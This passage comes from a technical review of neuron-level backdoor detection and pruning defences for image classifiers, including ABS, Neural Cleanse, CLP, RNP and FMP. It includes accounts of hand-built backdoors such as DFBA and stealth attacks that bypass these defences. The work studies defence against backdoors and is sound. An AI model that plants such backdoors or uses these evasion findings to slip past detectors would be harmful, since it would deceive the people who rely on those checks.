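| Traffic-sign detection | 6.0 | 0.51 | 3.7 | 1.15 | 3.3 |

Liu and colleagues report that a trigger rebuilt from any one of the compromised neurons reliably redirected images to the target label. Taken at face value, this result means that several neurons can each set off the backdoor alone, and that a scan testing one neuron at a time can find each of them.

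The researchers also tried rebuilding triggers from all the compromised neurons together. They tested this on 15 networks of one design, with five patch triggers and three levels of poisoning. The search maximised the sum of the neurons' activations, and they compared the resulting triggers with ones rebuilt from a single compromised neuron chosen at random. The joint triggers looked no better to the human eye, and both kinds had very high success rates. The researchers took this as support for working with one neuron.

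### What a working patch can show

The finding that any compromised neuron is enough follows partly from how Liu and colleagues defined "compromised". They counted a neuron only if the success rate of its patch was within five percentage points of the best among the ten candidates. When the best patch worked on every image, every neuron they counted therefore had a patch that worked on at least 95% of images. The definition doesn't guarantee that several neurons will qualify, so finding several is informative. But the count can't exceed ten, and it leaves out a neuron whose patch worked on 90% of images if the best patch worked on all of them.

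The comparison with joint triggers has a similar limitation. It used networks in which single neurons already gave very successful triggers, so joint triggers could add little. A more revealing test would have started with a network where every single-neuron patch failed and checked whether a group of neurons succeeded.

A more serious problem is that the patch changes the image rather than the neuron itself, so it can change other neurons' activations too. The search penalises such changes but doesn't forbid them. Suppose ten filters respond to a yellow square, and at least six must be active to trigger the backdoor. A search that starts from one of the ten may well rediscover the yellow square, because the square activates that filter. But the square also activates the other nine, so the network outputs the target label. The defender has correctly found a backdoor, but the filter she started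 from could not have triggered it alone.

The penalty should discourage this, but its relative strength seems to have mattered little. When Liu and colleagues varied the weight on the candidate's activation by a factor of 10,000 and kept the penalty on the other neurons fixed, the average success rate stayed at 98%. This could mean that the compromised neurons move independently, so the two goals rarely conflict, or that the penalty was too weak to stop the other neurons from moving, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

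The researchers had the real triggers for the networks they had trained, so they could have tested directly whether one neuron sets off the backdoor, by running the stimulation test on each compromised neuron at the output its real trigger produces. The first stage of ABS comes close because it holds the other neurons fixed, but its stimulation level isn't taken from a real trigger. The second stage uses a level that an image can produce, but lets the other neurons' outputs change.

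Even if each compromised neuron could set off the backdoor alone, a defender would need to know which layers the neurons were in to prune them. If five such neurons are in one layer, she has to delete all five. If they are in successive layers and each passes the signal to the next, deleting any one stops the backdoor. An average count over whole networks is consistent with either arrangement. It is also unclear whether each counted neuron is a whole filter, because the exact version of the ABS analysis treats each position in a feature map as a separate neuron, and a filter's feature map has many positions.

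### Training a network to avoid a single culprit

Liu and colleagues tried to defeat their own scanner by training backdoored networks with one of three added penalties. Each was meant to make several neurons act together, leaving no single compromised neuron to find.

- The first penalised the spread of activations within a layer, so that no neuron would be much more active than the others.
- The second penalised the average squared difference between a layer's activations on clean and triggered images.
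- The third penalised the largest such difference.

They used CIFAR-10 and three network designs, and strengthened each penalty until clean accuracy fell by more than 3% or, in some cases, until the penalised quantity was close to zero. ASR stayed at 100% throughout. ABS still detected all the networks, but it had to reconstruct triggers for the top 40 candidates instead of the top 10.

This is the paper's best evidence that the single-neuron approach is robust, since the networks were built to break it. The fourfold increase also shows that the ranking had become less reliable. Neurons that led to a working trigger no longer appeared consistently among the first ten. A scanner only needs more computing time to deal with this, but someone pruning from the same ranking might have to delete many harmless neurons before reaching the right ones.

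The test doesn't rule out that training can produce joint dependence, because all three penalties act on activations and a neuron's effect also depends on the weights that follow it. Two neurons can have the same activation while the next layer gives one of them a hundred times the weight. With the third penalty, two of the designs reached a largest difference near zero and still had an ASR of 100%, so tiny differences in the penalised activations may have been enough for the later layers to act on. To produce joint dependence, the training would have had to reduce how much of the backdoor one neuron could produce alone, and none of the penalties measured this.

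The results also apply only to the kind of attack that ABS assumes, in which each target label has one trigger that works on images of every class. Liu and colleagues tried a weaker kind, in which each of ten triggers moved images from one class to the next. ABS found nine of the ten, but it needed five extra images per class, and the deer label of a clean network also scored 100%. Liu and colleagues placed attacks that require a combination of triggers outside the scanner's scope, and ABS missed one such attack in a later test.

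### Holding a group fixed and changing the rest

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment closer to the direct test in *UNICORN*, which presents a method for reconstructing many kinds of trigger. They divided the activations of a network's last convolutional layer into a compromised part, which is most sensitive to the trigger, and a benign part, which responds mainly to ordinary content. They claim that once the compromised part takes the values the trigger gives it, the network outputs the target label regardless of the benign part.

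To check this, they kept the compromised part's activations as they were with the trigger present and replaced the benign part's activations with those from 100 randomly chosen clean images. ASR was 95.32%, so in the earlier notation $v(S)$ is about 0.95 for the compromised group $S$. This test is somewhat harder than the one that defines $v$, because the benign activations came from other images rather than a clean copy of the same image. The activations were also real, so exaggerated stimulation is not a concern.

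The experiment shows that a group of activations was sufficient, but it gives no result for a single filter. Wang and colleagues do not state how large the group was. When they reconstruct triggers, their method limits the compromised part to 10% of the layer's activations by default, which would be equivalent to about 51 filters in a layer of 512. A group of this size could contain one sufficient filter and 50 irrelevant ones, or it could contain more than enough filters for a six-of-ten backdoor. Repeating the experiment with progressively smaller groups would distinguish these cases.

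The check also covers only a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 with a yellow patch of three by three pixels. Another of their experiments gives broader but less direct support. They reconstructed triggers for eight attacks on a different network, with and without requiring that a small compromised part of the network determine the output. The reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of about 94% with the requirement and about 65% without it. Such a large improvement would be hard to explain if these networks had no small groups that could set off the backdoor alone.

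Wang and colleagues cite ABS in support of their claim, and the two sets of results are compatible. But showing that a group of neurons is enough to set off the backdoor is a weaker finding than showing that a single neuron is enough, and only the group finding has been measured with the real trigger's activations.

### Backdoors built by hand

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, showed that an attacker who edits weights directly may need only one neuron to control a network's answer to a single chosen image. The neuron responds strongly to that image and stays inactive on ordinary ones. An attack counted as successful if the network gave the attacker's label for the chosen image and the neuron stayed inactive on a validation set that the attacker had not seen.

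Adding such a neuron worked in 20 of 20 attempts on handwritten digits and in 13 of 20 on CIFAR-10. In the seven failures, some validation images activated the neuron. Replacing an existing neuron, which leaves the network's structure unchanged, worked in 17 of 20 attempts on digits. These neurons were near the output, not in the convolutional layers, and each responded to a particular image. They are therefore not backdoors in the usual sense, where adding the same trigger to any image has the same effect.

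The experiments also show why a network has room for such a neuron. In one CIFAR-10 network, Tyukin and colleagues could remove any one of 85 neurons in a layer of 128 without changing any answer on the validation set. An attacker can take over one of these neurons unnoticed. *Fine-Pruning* tries to remove this spare capacity, and Tyukin and colleagues also recommend pruning redundant neurons before sharing a network.

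In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor with a reusable trigger from a path of single neurons, one in each layer before the output. In a convolutional layer, the neuron is a whole filter. The first neuron on the path responds to the trigger and almost never to a clean image. Each later neuron amplifies the signal, and the last one raises the target class's score and lowers all the others. The attack, called DFBA, needs no training data or retraining. Its attack success rate was 100% on every dataset and network tested, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3%.

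DFBA proves that a backdoor can depend on one filter per layer. If no other connection carries the signal past a layer, the filter on the path is both sufficient and necessary at that layer. But someone designed this path, so we can't infer from it how often training on poisoned data produces the same arrangement.

Cao and colleagues also proved that, on images that don't activate the path, the backdoored network gives exactly the same output as a copy with the path deleted. They showed that a defence that examines only outputs on such images therefore can't distinguish the two networks, and that fine-tuning on these images leaves the path's weights unchanged. These results don't cover a scan like ABS, which changes activations directly. Raising a filter's activation on the path would raise one class's score and lower the rest, which is the pattern ABS ranks highly. ABS's later patch search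 might still fail, because a silent filter gives a gradient-based search no indication of how to change the image.

The proof also implies that a defender who finds the right filter can remove the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, because deleting the path doesn't affect images that don't activate it. *Fine-Pruning* should find this filter easily, since a filter that is inactive on clean images has the lowest possible average activation and should be among the first pruned. Yet Cao and colleagues report that DFBA bypassed six defences, including fine-pruning and a method that prunes filters according to how strongly they can amplify changes in their input.

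The later paper *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes DFBA as ineffective against state-of-the-art defences because it modifies neurons in all layers. The *HAMLOCK* attack can work with one modified neuron in the first layer, whose activation separates triggered images from clean ones. But the attack also relies on altered hardware, so the neuron acts as a trigger detector and does not show that one filter can set off a backdoor through the network alone.

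Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, include DFBA among the attacks designed without fully considering defences that inspect or change a network's weights. They compared 12 common attacks and 17 defences, and found that attacks designed to hide the trigger in the image, or its traces in the network's activations, still produced prominent backdoor neurons. Weight-based defences could easily weaken these attacks. This supports the view that ordinary backdoors are often concentrated enough for pruning to work, although a prominent neuron may not be able to set off the backdoor alone.

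## How do pruning defences rank filters one at a time?

A pruning defence scores each filter, then uses the scores to decide which filters to prune. The defender computes the scores from the network, perhaps a few hundred clean images, and in one case the poisoned training set. Because she doesn't have the trigger, each score measures a trace that researchers expect a backdoor to leave, such as unusually large weights or a second peak in the distribution of a filter's outputs.

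Some of these scores work only if a filter can act alone, so that activating it sets off the backdoor while the other filters keep their clean outputs. Most require only that the backdoor filters stand out from the rest on some measurement and that the network can do its ordinary task without them. Papers on pruning often treat these two assumptions as one, but either can hold without the other. If a backdoor needs six of its ten filters, no filter acts alone. But if the trigger raises all ten strongly and ordinary images don't, all ten still stand out, and a defender who deletes the ten top-ranked filters removes the backdoor. Conversely, a single filter can set off the backdoor by changing only slightly, because later layers amplify the change, and a score based on activations may rank that filter low.

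### A yardstick that requires the trigger

Researchers often judge a score by how well it agrees with the trigger-activated change, or TAC, which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, defined as the average change in a filter's output when the trigger appears. With $F_k(x)$ for the feature map of filter $k$ on image $x$, and $\hat{x}$ for the same image with the trigger,

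$$\text{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k(\hat{x})-F_k(x)\big\|_2$$

A defender can't compute TAC without the trigger, but researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can use TAC to check other scores.

Later papers drop the norm and average the signed change, so increases on some images cancel decreases on others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies this signed average to language models. It treats the average changes of all units in a layer as one vector and compares the directions of the vectors that two different triggers produce.

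Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, describe TAC as a measure of each neuron's contribution to the attack. Strictly, it measures how much a neuron responds, and the effect of that response depends on the weights that follow. The difference is easy to see in the last layer before the output, where the class scores are weighted sums of the neurons' activations. If $w_{t,i}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to the target class $t$, the trigger changes the target's lead over class $j$ by an average of

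$$\sum_i (w_{t,i}-w_{j,i})\,\text{TAC}_i$$

where TAC is the signed version. A neuron with a large TAC and equal weights to both classes contributes nothing to this sum. The sum also shows why a large TAC doesn't imply that a neuron can act alone: its own term may be far too small to overcome the lead of the correct class.

### Responses to a reconstructed trigger

The most direct substitute for TAC is to reconstruct a trigger and measure the response to that. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, model a trigger as a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

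$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta$$

For each class, the defender searches for the smallest mask that makes the network assign images of all other classes to it. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the rest, she treats it as the target label and the pattern found for it as the trigger. She then ranks the neurons of the second-to-last layer by how much more active they are on images with this trigger than on clean ones. She sets neurons to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the network no longer responds to the reconstructed trigger. The method requires correctly labelled clean images but no retraining.

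Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the top 1% of neurons were enough for the attack to work when they set all the others to zero. Yet in a traffic-sign network they had to remove nearly 30% of the layer's neurons to bring the attack success rate close to zero, which lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. Their explanation is redundancy, meaning that lower-ranked neurons can still trigger the backdoor after the top ones are removed.

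Redundancy is a plausible explanation, but the 1% figure overstates what those neurons can do while the others are active. The stimulation test leaves the other neurons at their clean outputs, whereas this experiment silenced them, which removed most of the evidence for the image's true class. In the earlier additive example, six backdoor filters are needed to overcome the correct class's lead, but one is enough if silencing the ordinary filters removes that lead.

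How well pruning works also depends on the layer. In a face-recognition network whose second-to-last layer had only 160 neurons, pruning that layer reduced ASR to 1.6% but also lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought ASR below 1% in all four networks with BadNets-style backdoors. This required removing at most 8% of the neurons and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

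The ranking depends on how well the defender reconstructs the trigger. In another face-recognition network, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the reconstructed trigger looked quite different from the real one. After the defender pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on 10.1% of images, but the real one still worked on 87.3%. The defender would have thought the repair had largely succeeded, because she could test only the reconstructed trigger.

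### Filters with unusually strong weights

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, or CLP, uses no images at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Zheng and colleagues reason that a trigger is a small change to the image that causes a large change in the backdoor filters, so those filters should have high constants. The exact constant is hard to compute, but for filter $k$ in layer $l$ it can't exceed

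$$\|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

The spectral norm $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. The product covers the earlier layers and is the same for every filter in layer $l$, so it doesn't affect their order. CLP therefore arranges each filter's own weights as a matrix $W_k$ and ranks filters by $\sigma(W_k)$. It first merges the weights with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each filter's output. With $\mu$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of these norms within a layer, it prunes every filter for which

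$$\sigma(W_k)>\mu+u\,s$$

The defender chooses only $u$, which was 3 for CIFAR-10. Across seven attacks on that dataset, CLP reduced average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy by 0.67 points. It took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

In a network with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that most filters with an exceptionally high TAC also had an exceptionally high bound. Inferring a high bound from a high TAC is safer than the reverse, because a high bound means that some change to the input might greatly change the filter's output, and that change need not be the trigger.

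CLP's threshold also makes it miss a backdoor that is spread across too many of a layer's filters. Suppose a share $p$ of the filters carries the backdoor, all with the same high norm, and the rest share a lower one. The backdoor filters then lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, however large the gap between the two norms. This exceeds the threshold of 3 only if $p$ is below 10%. In a layer of 512 filters, CLP would prune all the backdoor filters if there were 51 of them and none if there were 52. The limit holds for any distribution of norms, because at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie $u$ standard deviations or more above its mean. With the threshold of 5 that the researchers used on a larger dataset, CLP can prune at most 19 of the 512 filters.

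The best threshold also varies between network designs. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but that value did not work for the other designs. The researchers found that values between 3 and 4 generally did well.

Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration*, keep this kind of threshold but add three measurements from as few as ten clean images:

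$$\text{score}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{saliency}}{\text{correlation}\times\text{activation}}}\;\times\;\text{spectral norm}$$

Saliency is the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the filter's weights. The correlation term compares the filter's activations with those of other filters in its layer, and a low correlation makes the filter more suspicious. This is the only score in this section with an explicit term for relations between filters, but it would make several backdoor filters look less suspicious if their activations rose and fell together, even faintly, on clean images. Hashemifar and colleagues report that pruning reduced ASR by more than 50% and clean accuracy by 3 to 7%.

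### Traces of the poisoned training data

Two further scores look for signs that a filter saw two kinds of image during training. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, examined filters' outputs before the network replaces negative values with zero. Over many images, an ordinary filter's values roughly follow a bell curve. In a backdoor filter, the poisoned images form a second hump. If a share $\rho$ of the training images carries the trigger, the researchers model the values as a mixture of two normal distributions:

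$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)+\rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2)$$

They assume that the two means are far apart in backdoor filters and almost equal in all others.

Entropy-based pruning (EP) is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned. She trains a network on it, rescales each filter's values to a variance of 1, and computes their differential entropy, $-\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. A bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so a filter whose values form two humps has lower entropy. She prunes filters whose entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations below their layer's mean.

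Batch-normalisation pruning, or BNP, needs only the trained network and a few clean images. Batch normalisation stores the mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ of each filter's values from training, when poisoned images were present. The defender measures the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on clean images, and scores the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

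$$\log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

The stored mean mixes clean and poisoned data, so it is off by $\rho(\hat\mu-\mu)$, the poisoning rate times the trigger's average effect. If a tenth of the training data is poisoned, BNP has only a tenth of that effect to detect, and even less if poisoning is rarer. Against an attack that uses reflections as triggers, BNP left an ASR of 6.5% at a poisoning rate of 10% and 21.2% at 1%. A supplier can also rewrite the stored values and adjust the filter's scale and offset to compensate. The network then computes exactly what it did before, but BNP no longer finds a mismatch.

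On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned, the two methods left the attack success rate between 0.6% and 8.9% across seven attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. BNP took 0.39 seconds to run. Ten clean images were enough to remove three of the backdoors.

Zheng and colleagues call a neuron a backdoor neuron if deleting it reduces the network's loss on triggered images, measured against their true labels, by more than some threshold. They assume that at least one such neuron exists, and call this a prerequisite for every pruning defence. But their own scores can work without one. Suppose a backdoor uses ten filters and works fully when at least six remain, but not at all with fewer. Deleting one filter may barely change the loss, so no filter would meet the definition. The activations of all ten would still have two humps, and EP could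 find them.

### Unlearning the ordinary task

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, expose the backdoor by damaging everything else. Their method, RNP, uses about 500 clean images:

1. The defender trains the network to make mistakes on the clean images, changing all its weights, until its accuracy is close to random guessing.
2. She freezes the damaged weights and gives each filter a multiplier, which starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1. She adjusts the multipliers to recover as much accuracy as possible on the same images.
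3. She returns to the original network and prunes the filters whose multipliers ended up lowest, stopping when the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

The first step is meant to erase mostly ordinary features, since clean images don't activate the backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues observed that the damaged network tends to assign clean images to the target label. They say the recovery step then reuses dormant backdoor weights to make up for the lost features. A simpler explanation may be that recovery can only turn filters down, because the multipliers can't exceed 1, and turning down the filters that push images towards the target label would reduce the error.

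RNP needed both steps, because recovery alone did not reduce the attack success rate (ASR) and unlearning alone ruined clean accuracy. Making both steps act on individual weights, or both on whole filters, hardly affected the backdoor. Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP reduced average ASR from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. The researchers report that RNP works less well when at most 1% of the training data is poisoned, because the backdoor is then easier to hide among ordinary features.

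RNP gives each filter a multiplier, but it fits all the multipliers together, so each one depends on how far the other filters have been turned down. The procedure doesn't require a filter to act alone, only that the backdoor filters survive the unlearning and that the original network can do without them. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues) also starts from unlearning on clean data, but uses the resulting weight changes.

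### Filters that are too large for their ordinary work

Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning (MNP) is based on the premise that one filter may serve both the clean task and the backdoor. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) deleted filters one at a time from backdoored networks and recorded how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered images, using the attacker's target label as the correct label for triggered images. They call a filter clean if only the clean loss rises, backdoor if only the triggered loss rises, hybrid if both rise, and redundant if neither does. They found hybrid filters in networks backdoored by six different attacks.

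The researchers expect a filter's size, the norm of its weights, to grow with its usefulness, because training usually penalises large weights. A backdoor or hybrid filter has extra weights for the trigger, so it should be larger than its ordinary work justifies. MNP searches for such filters by giving each a multiplier $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(m)+\lambda\sum_k m_k\|w_k\|_2$$

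The second term penalises every filter that stays on, in proportion to its size. Switching off a filter therefore lowers the loss most when the filter is large but adds little to clean accuracy. Like RNP, this method fits all the multipliers together and needs only a small set of clean images.

The penalty alone was enough against classical attacks, including BadNets. Some advanced attacks produce smaller backdoor filters, which are hard to tell from redundant ones. Against these attacks, the defender first shrinks the ordinary weights by unlearning. The defender also runs a second search that protects filters important for clean accuracy, adds its multipliers to those from the first search, and prunes the filters with the lowest totals.

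Hybrid filters are a problem for any method that ranks whole filters. Even if a perfect score identified them, deleting them would harm the ordinary task. Xu and colleagues showed this with a backdoor they had designed to spread over many neurons. When they pruned by the true TAC, which no real defender could do, clean accuracy fell because the backdoor neurons were hard to separate from the others.

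*Temporal Poisoning* attributes its attack's resistance to pruning to the same cause. The attack is clean-label, meaning the poisoned training examples keep their correct labels. Pruning left ASR unchanged in three of the tested cases and reduced it by at most 28 percentage points in the others, with large variation between runs. The paper argues that the network must learn such a trigger in neurons that clean inputs already use. That may be true of the spiking networks it tested, which communicate in pulses, but clean-label poisoning doesn't always have this effect. EP reduced the ASR of a clean-label attack on an ordinary image classifier from 98.8% to 0.9%, while lowering clean accuracy by about half a point.

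### How many filters have to go?

If backdoor filters stand out clearly, a good ranking should stop the attack after a few deletions. Zheng and colleagues compared EP and BNP with ANP, which looks for filters by perturbing many of them together. They adjusted each method's threshold until ASR fell below 10%, then counted how many of the roughly 4,800 filters in a ResNet-18 it had pruned.

| Attack | EP | BNP | ANP |
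|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, one target label | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| BadNets patch, each class to the next | 7 | 10 | 235 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| Clean-label | 19 | 71 | 256 |
| Reflection | 79 | 6 | 186 |
| Different trigger for each image (IAB) | 10 | 6 | 36 |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 43 | 13 | 3 |
| Different trigger for each image (SSBA), larger dataset | 5 | 5 | 7 |

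No method was best in every row. The lowest count in each row shows that deleting between 2 and 19 filters was enough to remove the backdoor. These counts are upper limits, because a better ranking might have needed fewer deletions. They are strong evidence against massive redundancy in these networks, since a backdoor with dozens of interchangeable filters in one layer would have survived so few deletions.

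A low count of deleted filters can result from a few filters that each set off the backdoor alone or from a larger group that has to act together, so it doesn't show that any filter acts alone. For example, two deletions are enough to stop a backdoor that either of two filters can set off, and also one that needs at least nine of a group of ten.

Counts from other methods are higher, partly because those methods stop later. RNP was tested on 12 attacks and removed between 28 and 155 filters for each, including 41 for BadNets. Li, Lyu and colleagues conclude that only a few neurons are responsible for a backdoor. But RNP prunes as many filters as it can without losing too much clean accuracy, so many of the 41 may have had nothing to do with the backdoor.

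### Exciting one feature map at a time

Adversarial Feature Map Pruning (FMP) is based on the assumption that a filter can act alone. Huang and Bu (2023), in *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor*, reason that some feature maps extract the trigger and make the classifier return the target label whatever the image shows. If so, a defender can change clean images to excite one map at a time and check whether accuracy collapses, without reconstructing the trigger.

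1. For feature map $i$ and a clean image $x$, the defender adds a little random noise to obtain $x_0$. She then changes each pixel of $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that would increase the difference between the map's outputs on the two images, and keeps the result $x'$ within the valid range of brightness:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\Big(\nabla\,\big\|f_i(x_0)-f_i(x)\big\|^2\Big)$$

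2. She classifies the changed images and counts how many the network still gets right.
3. After doing this for all $N$ maps, she ranks them from the lowest accuracy to the highest and selects the first $N/p$.
4. She sets the weights of the selected filters to zero and adjusts their biases to keep their outputs close to zero.
5. She fine-tunes the whole network on clean images.

Without the noise, the two outputs would be identical and the gradient would be zero. Huang and Bu set $\varepsilon$ to 1/255, one step on the usual scale of pixel brightness. With $p=64$, the defender prunes about 1.6% of the maps, or roughly 75 in a ResNet-18. By default, she fine-tunes for ten passes over a tenth of the training data.

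Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, FMP reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 98.84% to 2.86%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.65% to 92.13%. The repaired networks also gave 87.4% of triggered images the correct label, rather than another wrong one. The table compares the remaining ASR with that of fine-tuning alone and of *Fine-Pruning*, which ranks filters by inactivity before retraining.

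| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | Fine-tuning alone | *Fine-Pruning* | FMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible patch | 97.2% | 1.5% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Blended | Faint pattern | 100.0% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 6.4% |
| Low Frequency | Smooth, hard-to-see change | 99.4% | 77.9% | 96.7% | 1.9% |
| SSBA | Different for each image | 98.8% | 71.6% | 82.9% | 2.9% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 98.8% | 22.3% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

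Average ASR after FMP was 0.25% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 0.32% on a set of German traffic signs.

Fine-tuning alone did as well as the full method against BadNets, so this result is no evidence for the ranking. The results for Blended, Low Frequency and SSBA are much better evidence, because neither fine-tuning nor pruning idle filters worked nearly as well as FMP. Pruning randomly chosen maps before the same fine-tuning would have been a stricter comparison.

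Huang and Bu tested the method's two settings, $\varepsilon$ and the fraction of maps pruned, on BadNets. ASR stayed between 1.2% and 2.3% as they raised $\varepsilon$ from 1/255 to 16/255. When they pruned an eighth of the maps instead of a sixty-fourth, ASR fell only from 1.7% to 1.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 87.7%. Fine-tuning would probably have removed this backdoor at any setting, so the stable ASR is weak evidence that the settings matter little.

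Even where FMP clearly works, its success doesn't establish that single filters set off the backdoor. The changed image affects many maps at once, as the patches that ABS builds do, and FMP doesn't even penalise changes in maps other than the one it is testing. It can therefore give a high rank to filters that set off the backdoor only together, provided that they respond to the same pattern. If each responds to a different part of the trigger, exciting one doesn't activate the others, and FMP may miss them all. In practice, then, FMP assumes only that one filter's preferred input is enough to set off the backdoor, which is somewhat weaker than assuming that the filter alone is enough.

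FMP's score also counts every wrong answer, whether or not it is the target label, whereas ABS looks for a neuron that raises one class above all others. FMP would therefore give the same rank to a map that sends every image to the target label and to one that scatters images over all the wrong classes. Some of the maps it prunes may be ordinary ones to which the classifier is especially sensitive, and fine-tuning then has to repair the damage from removing them.

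### Conflicting results for the same defence

Published results for these rankings vary widely, even against BadNets, the oldest attack. The table shows the ASR that four teams reported after defending against BadNets on CIFAR-10, all with a ResNet-18 or a close variant.

| Who ran the test | *Fine-Pruning* | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, who developed CLP | 3.0% | 1.4% | not tested |
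| Li, Lyu and colleagues, who developed RNP | 15.1% | not tested | 0.2% |
| Huang and Bu, who developed FMP | 16.1% | 94.8% | 55.0% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 100.0% | 33.1% | 6.9% |

CLP and RNP each performed best in tests run by their own designers. That may reflect careful tuning, but the teams also trained their networks differently and gave the defender different amounts of clean data. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues measured an average ASR of 29.3% after CLP and 62.7% after RNP. On traffic signs the order reversed, with 52.0% after CLP and 14.5% after RNP. They blame inaccurate estimates of TAC, which cause existing methods to prune the wrong neurons.

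A pruning defence can fail because its ranking is poor or because the defender cuts a good ranking in the wrong place. In one test, CLP reduced clean accuracy to 10.2% and left ASR at 100%, as happens when a network with ten classes assigns every image to the target label. It had pruned far too many filters, or the wrong ones. In another test, RNP left clean accuracy at 94.0% and ASR at 99.9%, so the filters it pruned mattered to neither task. Measuring ASR while pruning filters in ranked order, well past the chosen cutoff, would show which explanation is right. If ASR fell soon after the cutoff, the threshold was the problem, but if it stayed high until the network could no longer classify clean images, the ranking was.

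## When do ordinary backdoors depend on several filters at once?

Some backdoors survive pruning or escape ABS even though nobody trained them to evade filter scoring. Researchers who report such cases often conclude that several neurons have to act together. Their evidence is mostly that a defence failed or that many neurons responded to the trigger, and neither observation rules out a single sufficient filter. A defence can miss such a filter because the filter also responds to ordinary images, and other neurons can respond to the trigger without contributing to the backdoor.

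### A trigger made of two shapes

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, dispute ABS's assumption that one neuron can activate the backdoor alone. They argue that an attacker can evade ABS with a trigger that combines several features. Their example is a CIFAR-10 network whose backdoor activates only when a picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. They chose this trigger with ABS in mind, but planted the backdoor by ordinary data poisoning. ABS did not detect it. The attack worked on 99.9% of pictures with both shapes, and on 99.62% after *Fine-Pruning*.

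Veldanda, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *NNoculation*, infer from the two-part trigger that "multiple neurons are required" to encode the backdoor. They add that ABS could search over pairs of neurons, but that this would take much more computation and an attacker could respond by combining more than two shapes.

The *Fine-Pruning* result doesn't support this inference, because joint dependence should make a backdoor easier to prune. Simpler triggers also survived. The table shows the results from both papers. They apparently tested the same networks, since their figures before any defence are identical. Changes in clean accuracy are in percentage points.

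| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after *Fine-Pruning*, Veldanda and Garg | Change in clean accuracy | ASR after *Fine-Pruning*, Veldanda and colleagues | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle and square together | 99.9% | 99.6% | +0.6 | 42.3% | −8.9 |
| Post-it note | 99.8% | 99.7% | −0.9 | 24.1% | −3.2 |
| Sunglasses | 100.0% | 96.0% | −0.7 | 30.1% | −6.5 |
| Lipstick | 91.5% | 90.5% | +0.7 | 1.7% | −5.6 |
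| Photo filter | 90.1% | 45.5% | +0.3 | 3.8% | −6.7 |

In the first set of results, the backdoor triggered by a plain Post-it note survived pruning as well as the one triggered by two shapes. Clean accuracy fell more in the second set, which suggests that the defender pruned further. In that set, the two-shape backdoor was the hardest to remove, and pruning it lowered clean accuracy the most. Combined triggers may be harder to prune away, but this was also the only CIFAR-10 network in the table, so the trigger may not be the cause.

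Results from a network with several alternative triggers give a better hint about whether triggers use separate filters. In one face-recognition network, lipstick, an eyebrow highlighter or sunglasses could each produce the same target label. After the more aggressive run of *Fine-Pruning*, the attack success rate was 0% for lipstick, 2% for the highlighter and 68.3% for sunglasses. If all three triggers had depended on one filter in the pruned layer, deleting it would have stopped all three. The sunglasses trigger therefore probably had a route through the network that lipstick did not, although the fine-tuning after pruning may also have affected the triggers differently.

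### Where the network computes the "and"

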